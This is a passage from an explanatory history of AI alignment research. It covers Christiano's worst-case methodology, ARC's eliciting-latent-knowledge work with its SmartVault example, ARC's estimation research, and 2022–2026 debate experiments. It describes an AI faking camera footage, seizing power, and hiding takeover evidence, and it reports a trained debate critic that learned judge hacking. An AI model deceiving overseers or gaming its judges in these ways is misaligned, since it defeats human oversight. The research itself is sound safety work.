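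In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session at the end of April 2021, Christiano said he had left OpenAI mainly to do more conceptual and theoretical work, for which it was not the best place. He said he would probably have moved earlier if Irving's departure had not left him managing the alignment team. Many of the people he used to talk to had also gone, so he had less reason to stay.

He still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to do applied work. He had spent a long time there largely to build a team that would apply the best available alignment methods to the newest models. He thought AI might go wrong simply because developers do a poor job under pressure, even if alignment is not especially hard. If alignment did require big new ideas, someone would still have to test and implement them.

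### What Christiano believed while the experiments ran

It would be easy to assume that disappointing experiments sent Christiano back to theory. He denied this in March 2021, when Rohin Shah, the author of the *Alignment Newsletter*, questioned him in the comments on *My research methodology*. Christiano wrote that he had stopped doing theory for a while to help get applied work going, and was "definitely not" returning because he now believed the algorithms weren't ready. His account of his own views can be set beside the dates of the experiments:

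| When | Christiano's views and work | Tests of amplification and debate |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Moves towards applied work | None yet |
| Mid-2017 | Thinks something like amplification might work without many big changes | None yet |
| Early 2018 | Thinks it needs fundamental extra ingredients | Ought begins informal trials with people |
| May to October 2018 | Continues applied work at OpenAI | OpenAI publishes the digit debates, then the amplification puzzles |
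| 2019 | Writes about universality | Ought tests judges of expert answers, and OpenAI holds debates about physics |
| 2020 | Writes about inaccessible information and learning the prior | Ought reports on movie reviews, and Barnes and Christiano describe obfuscated arguments |
| 2021 | Leaves OpenAI and founds ARC | OpenAI publishes its book summaries |

If Christiano remembered correctly, he lost confidence in amplification before OpenAI had published any test of it, and he stayed in applied work for about three more years. So his doubts can't explain why he moved in 2021 rather than 2018, but Irving's departure and the later exodus help explain the timing.

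This is a recollection from three years later, but his earlier writing partly supports it. In a 2020 post about inaccessible information, Christiano said he had not become more pessimistic about amplification. Wei Dai asked him why he had said this when he proposed a different algorithm only a month later. Christiano answered that the post dealt with the same hard cases as his work on universality a year and a half before, and mostly explained them better. The universality work came before the physics debates. At that time, OpenAI had published only one test of amplification, the one on puzzles, and it had succeeded.

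The experiments did influence his theory in one respect. When he explained to Shah why amplification probably couldn't do all the learning, he cited obfuscated arguments, a problem Barnes's team had run into while studying human debates. He thought it should have been obvious in advance, but there had been too many possible problems to give each one enough attention, and the debates had shown which ones needed it.

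Applied work also had a drawback. Christiano told Shah that his move to it in 2016 was a large part of why his views stopped changing so quickly. He knew plenty of people who thought he had been wrong to leave theory then and would be wrong to return to it now.

Christiano had not given up on amplification either. In November 2021, when someone asked online whether it was still a live approach, he called it a plausible way to train AI systems beyond human ability, but said it was still more a research direction than a finished algorithm and that every version was unsatisfactory in some way. He had written about some of its limits before 2018, but couldn't tell then whether they required small adjustments or a fundamental change. He saw imitative generalisation as continuous with amplification and based on very similar assumptions.

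### The worst-case method

*My research methodology* explained how Christiano now worked. He wanted to prevent what he called egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. Most ways of preventing this depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how that changes as they grow. He was looking for a training method that would work however those facts turned out, and that could compete with unsafe methods. The search goes like this:

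1. Propose a training method.
2. Look for a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI or costs too much to compete.
3. Add detail to the story. If it contradicts itself or something known about the world, discard it and look for another.
4. If the story survives, change the method or find a new one.
5. If no story can be found, describe the method more precisely, which usually makes its faults easier to see.
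6. If a precise method still has no failure story, implement it and see how it works in practice.

When every known method failed and he couldn't think of a new one, Christiano would look for a general reason why alignment might be impossible. He counted finding one as a second kind of success.

One commenter compared this search to a technique for writing computer programs automatically. The goal is a method A that is safe in every plausible world w:

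∃A ∀w: A is safe in w

Because nobody can consider every world at once, the researcher keeps a short list of worlds in which earlier methods failed, finds a method A that is safe in all of them, and then looks for another world in which A fails. Christiano had moved from human feedback to amplification and then to imitative generalisation in this way, adding a harder case each time. When the technique is used on programs, a computer can sometimes prove that no counterexample is left, but Christiano could only report that nobody had thought of one.

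He claimed three advantages for this approach. It is often quicker to think of one story in which a method fails than to find out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can spend much of their time on simple or extreme cases, because the method has to work in those too. A method that survives has a good chance of working even if nobody can predict what future AI will look like or how fast it will arrive.

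A reader objected that the promise of speed was misleading, because a method has to survive every plausible story of how it could fail, and that solutions to toy problems often fail on practical ones. Christiano replied that the work would go quickly until someone found a method whose failures were hard to imagine, and that this was a long way off. His reply holds for rejecting a method, which takes only one such story, but it doesn't help much with confirming that a method works. He agreed that it was an open question how close a surviving method would be to working.

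Rejecting methods quickly can also discard useful ones. Human feedback fails at the first step because an AI might fake its camera footage. Christiano thought this was pretty likely to happen eventually, but far from certain and perhaps a long way off. Meanwhile, human feedback became a key part of ChatGPT. A worst-case failure is a reason for developers not to depend on a method forever, but it gives little indication of how long the method will be useful.

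Some of the stories are also strange, such as the AI that predicts the world atom by atom. Christiano knew that real networks would not reason so simply. He argued that a technique that fails when an AI reasons simply is unlikely to work when it reasons in more complicated ways, since no proposal he had seen relied on complexity to succeed. The argument is reasonable, but relying on it could lead researchers to reject a method that works because of some regularity in how real networks learn.

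Insisting on detail gives some protection against rejecting ideas too easily. In the *AMA*, Christiano said his most important research mistake was dismissing imitation learning between 2012 and 2014, when he gave up on machine learning approaches altogether. He noticed the mistake only when he tried to write out more carefully why he thought they were doomed.

### A 25–50% chance of what?

Christiano gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that "looks like it works", meaning that nobody can think of a plausible story in which it leads to egregious misalignment. This is not the probability that the strategy would be safe. In the *AMA* he put the chance of finding an algorithm that looks right on paper at about 50-50, and said that most people around him thought it unlikely but were glad he was trying.

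Christiano admitted that the estimate came mostly from "a soup of optimistic intuitions". Over ten years, he had progressed steadily from feeling almost hopeless to having a plausible answer to amplification's main limitation. Problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science also turn out surprisingly often to have either a solution or a clear reason why there isn't one. But those problems are usually defined exactly, so a theorist can fully specify a graph that defeats an algorithm, whereas nobody can specify every detail of a story about the world. Christiano considered this vagueness a big reason to be less optimistic about alignment.

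Dai drew the opposite lesson from cryptography, where the history of security proofs had made him much more pessimistic about alignment. Christiano suspected that theorists could usually have described the successful attacks beforehand, and that the main problem was that people give security too little priority. Neither of them worked through enough examples to settle the matter. Even if he had run out of objections to a method, Christiano would want more evidence before using it where failure would be catastrophic. He would want proofs of whatever could be proved, tests on inputs chosen to cause trouble, and experiments in which researchers made the training as bad as the safety argument allowed.

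Yudkowsky objected to how Christiano described the problem. Christiano's post called egregious misalignment an extreme and somewhat strange failure that people should be able to avoid regardless of the empirical facts. Yudkowsky replied that it is the default result of optimizing for almost anything, and that Christiano's description would lead newcomers to think it happened only if somebody added something unusual to the code. He also said that no one could yet describe how to avoid it in concrete enough terms for an ordinary machine learning engineer to start programming.

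Christiano changed the wording but defended the idea with an analogy. If opening a malicious file makes a computer record all keystrokes and send them to a stranger, he argued, something strange has gone wrong, even though software allows this unless programmers take precautions. Well-written code should prevent it regardless of how file compression works. He conceded that such failures are not necessarily easy to avoid.

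The analogy explains why it makes sense to aim for a method that never fails in this way. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint that no such method existed, and Christiano's own procedure had so far rejected every candidate. They also disagreed about the odds. Most of Christiano's optimism had little to do with theory and came from expecting improvised methods to work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely.

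### How convincing does a failure story have to be?

Shah liked the method but asked when a researcher should respond to a story by going back to look for a new algorithm. People had pointed out years earlier that amplification would struggle with translation, and Shah saw the argument about inaccessible information as mostly a clearer and more general version of that objection, so he asked what had changed.

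Christiano said that he set a low bar for failure stories, treating one as plausible until someone showed otherwise. Amplification had always had a failure story, except perhaps while he was writing about ALBA in 2016, and he had one by the time he finished. But a failure story did not automatically end work on an algorithm, because there was no clear line between changing an algorithm a great deal and replacing it.

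Shah then offered a story that would defeat any method. The designers overlook some situation, and the model learns a rule that works in every situation they considered but fails in that one. Christiano agreed that he would start from something like this, but said he would then ask what the rule was and why it led the AI to kill people. He would keep filling in details until the story either stopped making sense or seemed plausible enough. Shah answered that this took a fair amount of intuition and that he didn't think he could do it himself.

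Shah had found a real weakness. If two careful researchers would stop at different points, they could disagree about whether a method had passed, and the 25–50% estimate has no agreed test. This matters less when the aim is to generate ideas, since others can examine a story once someone has written it down. The answer to Shah's question also depends on what the researcher wants to do next. A rough story is enough reason not to rely entirely on an algorithm, but it is rarely a reason to stop experimenting with it. Christiano kept doing applied work for years after he had failure stories for amplification.

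### Testing before the theory is finished

Christiano wanted theory and applied work to go on in parallel, and did not intend to limit researchers to building methods with no known failure story. That limit would have ruled out the 2018 tests of amplification. He had three reasons for wanting both kinds of work. First, developers will eventually have to use alignment techniques, so they need practice and capable teams. Second, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming, in which case only empirical work would matter. Third, experiments might turn up unexpected problems, or facts that make alignment easier, and it is better to find these early.

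He also expected a good theory to leave some questions for experiments. For example, a theory might show that a safe method needs only a limited amount of extra resources compared with an unsafe one, but developers would need to know whether it needs 1.01 times as many or 101 times as many. He thought applied work would eventually take far more effort than theory, even if someone found a very good algorithm on paper.

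The record up to 2021 mostly supports working on theory and experiments in parallel. Training on human feedback gave OpenAI the practice Christiano wanted, and the physics debates revealed a problem theorists had overlooked. The puzzle experiments were less informative because they tested whether training was stable and did not address his doubts about what amplification could learn. But one person can't easily do both kinds of work at once, as Christiano's stalled theory showed, so the case for parallel work is stronger for a field with many researchers than it was for a handful of people at one company.

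Christiano told Shah that Irving had probably never been as worried about amplification's limits as Christiano himself was, partly because Irving had the more typical aim of finding something good enough to work in practice. By that standard, a failure story matters only if the failure is likely to happen before people can deal with it. Christiano accepted in his November 2021 comment that recursive reward modelling, for example, might break down only long after AI had transformed the world. He called his refusal to count on this a methodological choice, and said that most people cared more about whether an algorithm actually works.

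The problem with Irving's standard is that good results from today's models may not carry over to stronger ones. Irving himself later stressed this. He left DeepMind in December 2023 for a British government institute, and in *Reflections on AISI* (Irving, 2026) he wrote that AI companies' safety work tends to cover a fairly narrow range of strategies. Resolution, the non-profit he then co-founded, argues that the companies' experiments are unlikely to give confidence in advance that superintelligence will turn out well.

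But Irving has not adopted Christiano's worst-case method. Resolution plans to use theory and experiments as separate filters for false progress. Its founders write that debate is useless if practical training can't reach the theory's safe equilibria, and they look to learning theory and game theory to show which kinds of equilibria training will reach. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution says that theory offers more sources of ground truth than trying to raise test scores does. This is true when checking whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, but a proof can't show that a trained model satisfies them.

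A reader of a book of alignment essays argued more bluntly for testing. About a third of the book was about amplification, and the reader was tired of essays debating whether it was a good idea. The reader demanded that someone just try it and asked whether Christiano ever had. A commenter replied that the models weren't smart enough. You could ask GPT-3 why it was doing something, but it didn't seem to know, and if it could learn to tell you, that might work only because it was too stupid to lie convincingly. The commenter compared researchers to a medieval owner of a dragon's egg, who can practise on chickens and horses and think about dragons, but can't train a dragon until the egg hatches.

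A better answer to the reader would have been that Christiano and his colleagues had tried amplification in 2018 and it worked on small puzzles. The commenter was right that no experiment could yet test whether amplification stays safe when the model is stronger than its overseer, but that was no reason to delay testing whether people can break questions into parts, which Ought had already tested. By 2026, weak models were largely no longer a reason to delay experiments. Resolution was planning to hand experiments and mathematics to AI systems, though its founders warned that some of the systems' mistakes would be very hard to catch.

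## Eliciting latent knowledge and the Alignment Research Center's later theory

In Christiano's story about an AI that feeds cameras fake video, people had no way to learn what the AI predicted would happen off camera. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) addressed this gap in ARC's first report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They asked how to train a model to report what it knows when people cannot check its answers. The problem is usually called ELK, after the title.

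### A vault and two reporters

Their example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a camera and many devices for stopping robbers. The devices are too complicated for people to operate well, so an AI runs them:

1. A model called the predictor takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow.
2. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments.
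3. A search tries many sequences of actions, and the AI carries out the one whose predicted footage scores best.

People can understand a simple plan, such as shutting a door on a robber, but not one that coordinates thousands of devices, which they have to judge by the camera footage. The footage may look identical whether the plan protects the diamond or swaps it for a good fake. Extra cameras would help for a while, but the search would then select plans that fool all of them.

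Christiano and colleagues proposed to question the predictor instead. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly predicts that the footage will still show a diamond. To do this, it must represent the screen somewhere in its calculations. Developers could add a reporter, which reads those calculations and answers questions in English. If the reporter answered that the diamond was gone, people could reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked.

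The obvious way to train a reporter is on easy cases. A weak AI runs the vault, so people who watch the footage can be sure what happened, and the reporter learns to match their answers. The hope is that it will also answer honestly in harder cases. But two very different reporters would match all the training answers:

- The direct translator finds the parts of the predictor's calculations that correspond to things people talk about, and reads the answer from them.
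- The human simulator looks only at the actions and the footage, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

Suppose the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in and around the vault. When asked whether the diamond is on the pedestal, the direct translator searches those positions for the diamond, while the human simulator never checks them.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Training answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
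|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes in | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A robber takes the diamond and tapes a crooked photograph of it over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A robber fits a perfect screen over the lens and takes the diamond | The diamond | None, because people can't tell | No | Yes |

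The two reporters differ only in the last case, which nobody can label reliably. If someone includes it in the training data anyway, they will probably answer "yes", and training will favour the human simulator. Labelling mistakes in the easier cases also favour the simulator, because it copies them and the translator doesn't. Christiano and colleagues mostly ignored such mistakes and assumed that both reporters fit the training data equally well. That was enough to reject the method, because they were looking for one with no plausible failure story.

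To make their arguments concrete, they assumed that the predictor and the people reason with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as whether a door is open, with arrows showing which depend on which. The predictor and the people may use different variables.

### Better training answers

Developers could break the tie if they had cases where the training answer was right but an observer would be wrong. For example, a trusted person could run the vault, try to fool other people, and then supply the answers. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws that a person might think of. The trusted person exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore gets the answer wrong.

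But a reporter could instead simulate a more thorough observer who checks all 100. This reporter would do as well in training as the direct translator, though it would still miss a plan that relied on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

Here, amplification and debate serve as ways to train assistants that teach people what they are missing. The operator could then stage subtler tampering and label it correctly. Christiano and colleagues assumed for the sake of argument that these methods worked, and that the assistants did research as well as they could and reported it honestly. They thereby set aside the problems of obfuscated arguments and judges' errors.

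Their counterexample was that the assistants might need far more computation than the predictor to reach the same knowledge. Training adjusted the predictor's parameters until its predictions were accurate, while the assistants have to work through steps that people can follow. As a comparison, ARC imagined a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, and another model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might take much more computation to train. ARC wanted a solution that needed only slightly more computation than training an unsafe model. Within that limit, the assistants might teach people only part of what the predictor knew, and a bad reporter could simulate the best-informed people the limit allowed.

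Imitative generalisation might close the gap, but it had the same weakness Christiano had already found with his atom-by-atom AI. The description that best predicts the footage may have no variable for a diamond or a robber, so people using it might still be unable to tell whether the diamond was safe.

They could study the description. Christiano and colleagues imagined aliens handing us the program that simulates our universe. Scientists might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover the universe's rules, but with the program, people might find themselves in it within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once someone had found it. A large team, or a tree of people and assistants as in amplification, could perhaps do this for any predictor. But nobody would have time to do it during training, and Christiano and colleagues couldn't say how the team would recognise the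 right match.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) called this part of ELK ontology identification, the search for the correspondence between a model's concepts and people's. ARC did not know whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Other researchers had already described similar problems. The announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, said the main contribution was a range of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seemed hard.

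### Penalties for the human simulator

If two reporters give the same answers in training, developers can still choose between them by how they work inside. The usual way is to add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = errors on questions + λ × penalty

Here λ sets how much the penalty counts. Neither reporter makes errors in training, so the one with the smaller penalty wins.

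The penalty could be for complexity. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people think, whereas the direct translator needs only a dictionary between two sets of concepts. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more complicated. Suppose simulating a person takes 10 million parameters, while translation takes 1 million for a small predictor and 20 million for a large one. The penalty would then favor the translator for the small predictor but the simulator for the large one. A dictionary that covers only questions about diamonds would be shorter, but Christiano and colleagues saw no obvious limit to its length either.

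A penalty on computation looks more promising. To answer one question, the human simulator has to reason through a person's whole picture of the world, while the direct translator can look up results that the predictor has already worked out. This advantage might last as models grow, but it disappears if the training questions are easy for people to reason about, because simulating a person then takes little computation. Very hard questions don't necessarily help either, since neither reporter could decipher an encrypted message, for example. The authors could not rule out that some set of questions would give the translator a lasting advantage, and left this for further research.

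They also considered penalizing a reporter based on how much of the predictor's computation must finish before it can answer. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen tears hours later. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has worked out whether the screen will tear, because a person would notice the tear.

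This penalty fails if the robber is more careful. The robber first installs a perfect screen and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the screen is in place, people are already certain to believe the diamond is safe, although the theft is still undecided. One kind of reporter answers "yes" as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will think it is. This reporter can answer immediately, whereas the direct translator has to keep reading and so receives the larger penalty.

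Another idea is that developers could penalise the human simulator for working with many different predictors. It can do so because it needs only the footage and the actions, whereas the direct translator relies on the internal variables of one predictor. The translator might test whether the 38th and 187th variables are equal, for example, which would be meaningless in another predictor. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the right predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. This adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe, and even an enormous one may be, just as a simulation of trillions of atoms can follow a few laws of physics.

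Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose two thefts are almost identical, but the edge of the screen is visible in only one. A human simulator reports tampering only in that case, and a person who sees both answers may become suspicious. But a more elaborate simulator could predict which checks people will apply and give answers that pass them. How hard this is depends mostly on how people think, not on the size of the predictor, so for a large enough predictor it may take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight".

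Each of these penalties still had a counterexample, but the counterexamples had become quite specialised. The complexity penalty fails only if translation takes more parameters than simulating a person, and the penalty on working with many predictors fails only if the predictor is simple to describe. Combining the penalties might leave few cases in which they favour the human simulator over the translator. The authors had first thought the main problem was finding any penalty that favoured the translator, but by the end they weren't sure there was a fundamental obstacle.

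ARC also hoped to use amplification once it had a solution to ELK. In a deliberately silly example, ARC supposed that the most efficient way to train a very capable AI was to reward it for baking delicious cakes, and that the AI eventually seized power to make people give every cake full marks. ARC would instead search for instructions that let a person and AI assistants bake equally good cakes. With a solution to ELK, they could ask what the instructions implied for the people affected. They would then score possible futures, and a new AI would train on those scores. Amplification provides a patient overseer, who can score futures sensibly only if a solution to ELK provides the facts.

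### Objections and a prize

Christiano and colleagues accepted that ELK might never be a serious problem in practice. A reporter trained on easy questions might turn out to be honest. Or developers might need only AI systems weak enough for debate to supervise, and those systems could find a solution for stronger ones. But the researchers feared that a method that worked on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to replace it.

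Their report does not, however, estimate how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. A reporter that was honest 95% of the time would fail ARC's standard but would still be useful alongside other safeguards.

The definition of the problem is also open to attack, because it depends on what a model "knows". The authors had no formal definition. They offered some signs that a model knows its answer is wrong:

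- The question is about something concrete, and the model can predict how people use the words in it.
- The fact affects what the camera shows.
- Some feature of the model's calculations tracks the fact, and the model predicts better because of it.

The stolen diamond meets all of these. They replied that every proposal so far had failed on cases as clear as this one, so researchers could make progress without settling the harder ones. Clear cases are enough to reject a proposal, but if one survived them all, nobody could prove that it solved ELK without first deciding what counts as knowledge.

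Many machine learning researchers also told ARC that theory gives too little feedback to keep researchers on track. ARC answered that the search for counterexamples provides this feedback. Its researchers also made forecasts that others could check. Christiano gave about a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. By the end of 2022, ARC was working on a different approach, and it later dropped most of the approaches in the report.

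Meanwhile, in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC had offered outsiders between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle the counterexamples ARC knew about. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the first round drew 30 proposals from 25 people, eight of whom shared $70,000. Jacob Hilton, one of the eight, later became ARC's vice president of research. ARC's website gives final totals of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for $274,000 in all.

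### From reporters to explanations

ARC's new approach, which it called mechanistic anomaly detection, was to check whether a prediction had its usual explanation. This did not require a reporter to translate the predictor's concepts. Normally, the predictor outputs an image of a diamond because there is one on the pedestal and light from it reaches the lens. When a screen covers the lens, the predictor outputs the same image for a different reason. If people had an explanation of the normal cases, they could check whether it also accounted for the new one, and reject the plan if it didn't.

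To build such a detector, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needed to define exactly what an explanation is. Proofs about large neural networks are usually infeasible, so ARC turned to heuristic arguments, which resemble proofs but treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. In 2022 ARC described formalizing this "presumption of independence" as central to its approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

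Mathematicians already reason this way about twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime, so if n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime for about 1 number in 191. But when n is odd, n + 2 is odd too, which changes the estimate to 1 in 95. Allowing for division by 3 changes it to 1 in 127, and allowing for larger primes brings it to about 1 in 145. Each step accounts for another connection between n and n + 2, but the result is still an estimate and not a proof.

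Work on anomaly detection has since stalled. Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. Some of his colleagues remained optimistic, but the idea was "mostly on the back burner" while ARC tried to explain why models perform well in the first place.

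### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC adopted a more concrete goal. The usual way to find out how often a model does something catastrophic is to run it on many inputs and count. But a thousand runs reveal little about a failure that happens once in a billion, or about a model that behaves well whenever an input looks like a test. Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues (2025), in *Competing with sampling*, proposed estimating such averages by analysing the model's internal calculations instead. Under their matching sampling principle, for any computation with random input, some "mechanistic" method is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute. Winer admitted that ARC had no clear definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, the method may never assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

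ARC has struggled to understand even tiny trained networks. In January 2026, Hilton released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters (*AlgZoo*, Hilton 2026). The largest that ARC more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but failed.

Work on networks with random weights was more successful. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons, simple networks in which numbers pass through a series of layers, when the inputs follow a bell curve. For a single unit that outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, a formula gives the average as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, if the inputs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Averaging the outputs for 10,000 random inputs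 would typically miss by about 0.006. The team extended this kind of calculation to whole networks by carrying a summary of the distribution from layer to layer. The summary includes averages, how pairs of values vary together, and finer corrections.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, sampling takes more computation than the method, by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests on networks 256 units wide with two hidden layers, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than that of sampling with the same computation. With four hidden layers, it was 10 to 100 times smaller. With eight, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

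The results on rare events matter more for safety. With computation equivalent to 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 to within 30%. Drawing 5,695 samples would almost always miss such an event. The team also used the method's estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees apply to random networks and training makes a network less random.

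In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compared the result to the base case of a proof by induction. He expected ARC's next step, updating its estimate as training changes the network, to be much harder. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

A public contest tested the base case further. In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. The first phase with prize money used networks 32 layers deep. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, reported in *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* that the best entries mostly used variations of sampling. The organisers then made the networks four times wider and half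 as deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. The first phase shows how far ARC's lead depended on shallow networks, but it doesn't refute ARC's principle, since contestants may have missed a better method.

On 4 December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic method always beats sampling, is false. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/n after n samples, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic method could always keep the corresponding sum finite. It found such methods for several problems, including estimating what share of possible inputs satisfies a random logical formula, but an internal OpenAI model then found a counterexample to the general claim. The counterexample doesn't refute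 the original principle, which requires only that a mechanistic method match sampling.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, after leading AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), he described the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thought very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, to which he gave less than even odds. One defence of the second bet, given in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that ordinary training could have looked just as hopeless. Someone might have doubted that it could learn a general rule about falling objects instead of separate facts about apples and pears.

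Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He also thought that if ARC's approach was going to fail, there was a good chance ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

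A commenter on *Returning to ARC* objected that even a complete explanation of a network would not show which of its actions serve people's purposes, because that depends on what people meant and on the situation. Winer had said that the most neglected part of ARC's agenda was the question of what to align a model to.

In the same discussion, Christiano explained to another reader how an estimator might still help. People could ask it how likely they would be to find something horribly wrong if they investigated an incident, and its estimate should jump when a takeover attempt began, even though it would never state that a model was trying to take over. This fails if the AI could also hide the evidence from investigators. He wrote that to cover that case, ARC would eventually have to work out how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not just the observations. A reporter for the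 vault would have needed the same ability in order to tell a real diamond from a picture of one.

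## Debate and latent-knowledge methods tested on language models, 2022 to 2026

ARC's vault was a thought experiment, but by 2022 language models could follow instructions and argue for an answer, so researchers could begin to test debate and methods for finding latent knowledge on real models. Early debate studies mostly measured whether debate helps a judge reach the right verdict. In 2026 researchers began to publish results from training models to win debates in which the models choose their own answers.

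### Debates about a text the judge can't read

Most of the early studies used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of several thousand words. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people write short arguments for right and wrong answers. The arguments did not significantly improve the accuracy of human judges who lacked full access to the passage, even with a second round of replies.

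Julian Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where only the debaters could read the passage. With skilled human debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% for consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. Debate between GPT-4 models showed no such advantage. Khan and colleagues (2024) then found that debate between stronger models did help. Weaker models acting as judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges reached 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

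In both studies, the debaters' advantage was that they could read a text the judge couldn't, much as the debaters in OpenAI's 2018 digit experiment could see the whole picture. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate helps less when the judge can read the passage too. Some of the gain therefore probably came from the debaters finding evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge check an argument.

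Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). When no text was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. They noted that their experiments gave no direct evidence about debate as a training method.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters got better at winning. An attempt by another researcher in 2023 had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues did not find the same improvement with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer without an opponent. Because the researchers assigned the sides, debaters often had to defend wrong answers, so the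 experiment couldn't show whether training leads debaters to choose better ones.

### Training a proposer and a critic

In July 2026, Wells and colleagues reported experiments in which the debaters were free to choose what to argue. One copy of the model Qwen3-30B, the proposer, wrote a solution to a competition mathematics problem, and another copy, the critic, criticised it. In a longer version, the proposer replied and the critic had the last word. A weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, then judged whether the solution was valid. The judge never changed and did not have the correct answers. A run of 100 training steps of 512 debates each cost about $250.

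With this judge, the proposer's solutions to new problems improved more under debate than when the proposer trained to persuade the judge unopposed, but less than when the team rewarded correct answers directly. When the team used Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods performed about equally well, because this judge could tell right solutions from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

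The critic, however, learned judge hacking, or winning a judge's approval through the judge's errors instead of correct answers. It condemned every solution in harsh, emotive language. In the longer version, it first agreed that a solution looked correct, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. After about 50 steps, the weak judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because the judge rejected correct solutions.

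The solutions kept improving anyway. A proposer that usually loses can still lose less often by giving better solutions, so a judge that is too harsh may still provide a useful training signal. The critic was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, whether or not its criticism was honest. Wells and colleagues considered penalising critics for false criticisms that the proposer exposed, or having both sides write their final statements simultaneously. They did not know whether such changes would produce a robust game or lead to subtler failures, as rule changes in the 2019 physics debates often had.

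Their reported results came from one random seed, a single set of the random choices that affect training, so the methods might have ranked differently in another run. They also spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for one-sided persuasion, and did not compare the trained critic with an untrained one.

### Google DeepMind's result on reward hacking

In August, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) reported a larger experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the reward). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class against a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and used harder problems than Wells and colleagues, whose model could already solve most of its problems at the start. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited each of the model's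 turns to 768 tokens.

The DeepMind model played both Alice, who solved the problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that based rewards directly on them.

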